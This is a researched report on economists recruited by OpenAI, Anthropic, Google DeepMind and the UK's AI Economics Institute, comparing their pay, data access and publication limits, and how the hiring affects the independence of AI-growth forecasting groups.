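| Economist | New post | Date | University |
|---|---|---|---|
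| Ronnie Chatterji | Chief economist, OpenAI | October 2024 | Duke |
| Anton Korinek | Head of transformative AI research, Anthropic | March 2026 | Virginia |
| Alex Imas | Director of AGI Economics, Google DeepMind | By June 2026 | Chicago |
| Simon Johnson | Chair, UK AI Economics Institute | June 2026 | MIT |
| Chad Jones | Anthropic's research institute | By July 2026 | Stanford |

None of these economists has given up a professorship. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post article, reports that the four at companies are on leave. *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* (Wong, 2026) still described Johnson as a professor at MIT seven weeks after his appointment.

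### What the companies want economists to study

On 22 October 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had appointed Chatterji as its first chief economist. He had coordinated the US government's $52 billion programme for the semiconductor industry. His job at OpenAI was to study how AI, including the building of data centres, affects growth and employment. Two days later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which had previously included an economic research group. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can.

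OpenAI also takes on academics part-time. It lists Annie Liang of Northwestern, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School as Economists in Residence. They lead their own projects and advise on the company's projects. Three doctoral students work there as visiting researchers.

Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior AI Economist* to look beyond near-term effects and build simulations of the economy after AGI. The deadline was Monday 16 September, which suggests that the advertisement dates from 2024, around the time Epoch AI was looking for its own economist. In January 2026 DeepMind advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in London, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). Imas probably filled that post, though under a slightly different title.

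Imas studies what people want to buy as well as what machines can make. He told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When the print was one of a kind, they bid much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they bid far less for the human-made print, but their bids for the AI-made print didn't change. Such preferences could decide whether people still earn wages once machines can do everything.

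Anthropic recruited the economists closest to the forecasting groups. Korinek had advised the company through an outside council since June 2025 (UVA Darden, 2025). He joined when Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, an in-house research body, in March 2026 (Campus Technology, *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic confirms that he is on leave from Virginia and leads work on how transformative AI could change the nature of economic activity. *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, from Stanford's SIEPR, confirms Jones's recruitment. Jones developed the growth model that Davidson, Epoch and Trammell started from.

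An undated job listing, *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*, is also probably from Anthropic, because it mentions an "economic index" and Anthropic publishes one. The economist would build macroeconomic models of transformative AI and publish forecasts of GDP, productivity and unemployment. Epoch advertised a very similar job.

Anthropic already publishes growth scenarios. According to *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, annual growth in these scenarios ranges from 2.4% to 5.4%, and reaches 15.4% in the extreme case. The lowest figure is about what the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected overall. The highest is more than four times their median forecast for rapid AI progress, and that scenario also has unemployment of 12% overall and 18% among people who do cognitive work. The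 article objects that economic studies of AI, including Anthropic's, mostly focus on how much more people could produce and rarely on what they would want it for.

### The UK's AI Economics Institute

The UK government is hiring for similar work. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) announced a joint body of the Treasury and the science department on 8 June 2026. Johnson, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, chairs the institute, and a director and a chief economist will run it. It is modelled on the government's AI Security Institute and will employ outside economists as well as civil servants.

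The AI Economics Institute will measure AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth. According to its prospectus, it will also build economic models and scenarios of how those effects might develop, so it will need some of the same skills as Epoch. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and the institute is exploring what data it can get from the tax authority and the national statistics office. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share insights about AI use. The government says it will publish "selected analysis", so it may not publish everything.

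### Advertised pay

The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a nonprofit that studies severe risks from AI, has also advertised for an economist. The table compares CARMA's *Senior Economist* with Epoch's advertisement and OpenAI's *Senior Economist* (2025).

| Employer | Date of advertisement | Salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Online by 18 December 2024 | $110,000–150,000 | $130,000 |
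| CARMA | Undated | $140,000–190,000 | $165,000 |
| OpenAI | 28 July 2025 | $280,000–400,000 | $340,000 |

The midpoint of OpenAI's pay range is about 2.6 times Epoch's and twice CARMA's. The bottom of OpenAI's range is nearly double the top of Epoch's. These figures leave out equity, which a nonprofit cannot offer, so the full difference is probably larger.

But OpenAI's job had stricter requirements than those at Epoch and CARMA. OpenAI's economist had to work in San Francisco and have a doctorate, experience with large government datasets, and a specialism in labour economics, applied microeconomics or the study of industries. A growth theorist would not have been an obvious candidate. Epoch and CARMA offered remote work and did not insist on a doctorate, though CARMA preferred one. CARMA wanted models of dangers such as mass unemployment, financial shocks and the concentration of power.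 Some of OpenAI's higher salary therefore paid for qualifications and the cost of living in San Francisco.

Salaries for famous economists are harder to find, and there is no public figure for what Jones, Korinek or Imas earns. The nearest evidence is on AI researchers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 of them over two decades. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. Economists may well earn less, but nonprofits have still been working with much smaller sums. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the dangers of advanced technology, announced a grant of $109,564 for Korinek's research on transformative AI (Future of Life Institute, *University of Virginia*, 2025). The grant was roughly equal to the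 lowest salary Epoch was offering for a single researcher.

### Data, computing power and tenure

Companies can also offer economists data that nobody outside has. OpenAI (2025) reported that people were sending its tools more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. But Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left the company in May 2026, told Tiku that such data can't show whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker. A researcher would have to watch the employer redesign the work to see that. Tax records could at least show who lost their job or took a pay cut afterwards, so the British institute may end up with better data on this question than the companies.

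For forecasters of explosive growth, the valuable data is about AI companies' own research. A company can see how much computing and labour went into each improvement, while Davidson and Epoch could only estimate the returns to software research indirectly. In its research agenda for the institute, Anthropic (2026) promises more detail on how AI tools have sped up its work and asks how to measure the overall speed of AI research.

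Economists who want to know whether an intelligence explosion is likely also have a good scientific reason to join an AI company, apart from the pay. The experiments that Ho, Whitfill and Trammell proposed would be much easier to run at a company with many chips.

Professors can keep their tenure while on leave, which makes a company job less risky because they can go back if they dislike the work. This helps companies more than nonprofits, since a professor willing to take leave can choose the employer with more money and data.

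Nonprofits can offer economists freedom. CARMA, for example, promised its economist "significant intellectual autonomy" to propose and lead research. The value of that autonomy depends on how much companies restrict publication.

### What company economists may publish

In June 2026 OpenAI invited outside academics to submit proposals for its Economic Research Exchange (OpenAI 2026). It pays each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, so a six-month project would get $70,000. Projects also get usage data under a confidentiality agreement, but not the conversations themselves. OpenAI chose 14 projects for the first round.

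Researchers in the programme control the design and analysis of their studies, but OpenAI must review them before publication. The company says the review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal conditions for using confidential data, but "appropriate context" is vague and could easily cover a disagreement about what a result means. OpenAI also says it will not make public claims without credible measurement. That rule is sensible for a study of current jobs, but it would be hard to apply to the forecasting groups' models of an economy that doesn't exist yet.

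Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, made the most direct allegation in Tiku's article. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He compared this to working for Exxon and wanting to write freely about climate change. He would not name the companies, so readers cannot check the claim or know whether any of the papers were about economics.

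The companies defended their research in general terms. Michael Appel, a Google spokesperson, said that society needs more research and data so that decision-makers can respond to events. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, had said in May that its work produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Chatterji wrote that his team publishes quickly so that policymakers can still act on the results. None of these statements addresses whether a company has ever blocked a paper. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* also acknowledges that a small team inside an AI company cannot be the only source of truth.

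Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who wrote with Brynjolfsson about AI and central planning, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 in protest over advertising and announced the resignation in a New York Times article. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig doubted that OpenAI would keep its promise not to let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. By March, Hitzig was at Anthropic, connecting its economic research to the training of its models.

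Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers publish less and patent more after moving to industry. This may not hold for economists, because they have little to patent and companies hire them partly to write for the public. Anthropic's scenario with 12% unemployment is some evidence that the company will publish bad news. But a forecast of 15% growth implies that AI companies' products will be extremely valuable, so an alarming forecast can still be good for business and doesn't rule out bias.

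Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, has described a role that goes beyond publishing. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), his team tries to weigh harm to the public from the company's decisions against its commercial interests. It is also testing whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though McCrory doesn't know if that is possible. Economists could not run that test from outside the company, but they will find it harder to judge the company's decisions impartially if they helped make them.

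### Fewer independent reviewers and co-authors

None of the economists appointed above came from the staff of Epoch AI, Forethought or the Forecasting Research Institute, and the best-known people to leave Epoch founded their own company, Mechanize. But some of the groups' outside reviewers and co-authors are now less independent. Jones and Korinek reviewed the groups' work, and Korinek co-wrote some of it. Universities used to pay their salaries, but now Anthropic does, and it has a large financial interest in how people expect AI to develop.

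When an economist joins an AI company, people may receive their research differently even if the research stays the same. Korinek told the University of Virginia that fully automating AI research might bring a growth explosion within as little as three years (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). Because he works at Anthropic, some people will hear this as marketing, although he was studying the question long before he joined. He still co-directs the university's initiative on transformative AI, so he remains in academia, but this makes his two roles hard to separate.

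Economists at these organizations still collaborate with one another. Imas and Trammell appeared together on Patel's podcast, and Anthropic has published a review of worker retraining by Maxim Massenkoff, who works there, and David Roodman, whom it calls an independent researcher. Roodman has now worked on economics for Open Philanthropy, Epoch and Anthropic. With so few specialists, a funder, a forecasting group and an AI company may agree partly because they drew on the same people's views. Joint papers could become harder to write if one author has information about unreleased models that the others aren't allowed to see.

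Forecasting groups are likely to rely more on early-career economists and on joint appointments such as Trammell's at Epoch and Stanford. They have an advantage in recruiting economists without a doctorate, because OpenAI's senior post required one. Competition for doctoral students is stronger, because OpenAI takes them as visiting researchers, and Akcigit and colleagues found that industry increasingly attracts younger AI researchers. Groups might also train economists who then leave for much higher pay.

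Even people who stay may have a conflict of interest. Stephen Casper, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic in the future. Someone with that hope has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Casper has promised never to take such a job, but he would accept AI companies' money if it came through a third party.

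In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to outside economic research, more than four times Open Philanthropy's known grants to Epoch. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says that most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, with none below $1 million. The fund is mainly for large trials of policies such as retraining, income support and guaranteed jobs, so it is a poor fit for work on growth models. Independent research institutes can apply, but a forecasting group that received a grant would be taking money from a company whose progress it is supposed to forecast.

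Governments face a similar problem. In July the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, chose Jones, an academic on leave at Anthropic, to help lead a task force on how AI and other technologies affect productivity and jobs. Anthropic says he serves as an independent expert. The other two leaders are Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive, so Jones is the leader who comes closest to being an outside economist.
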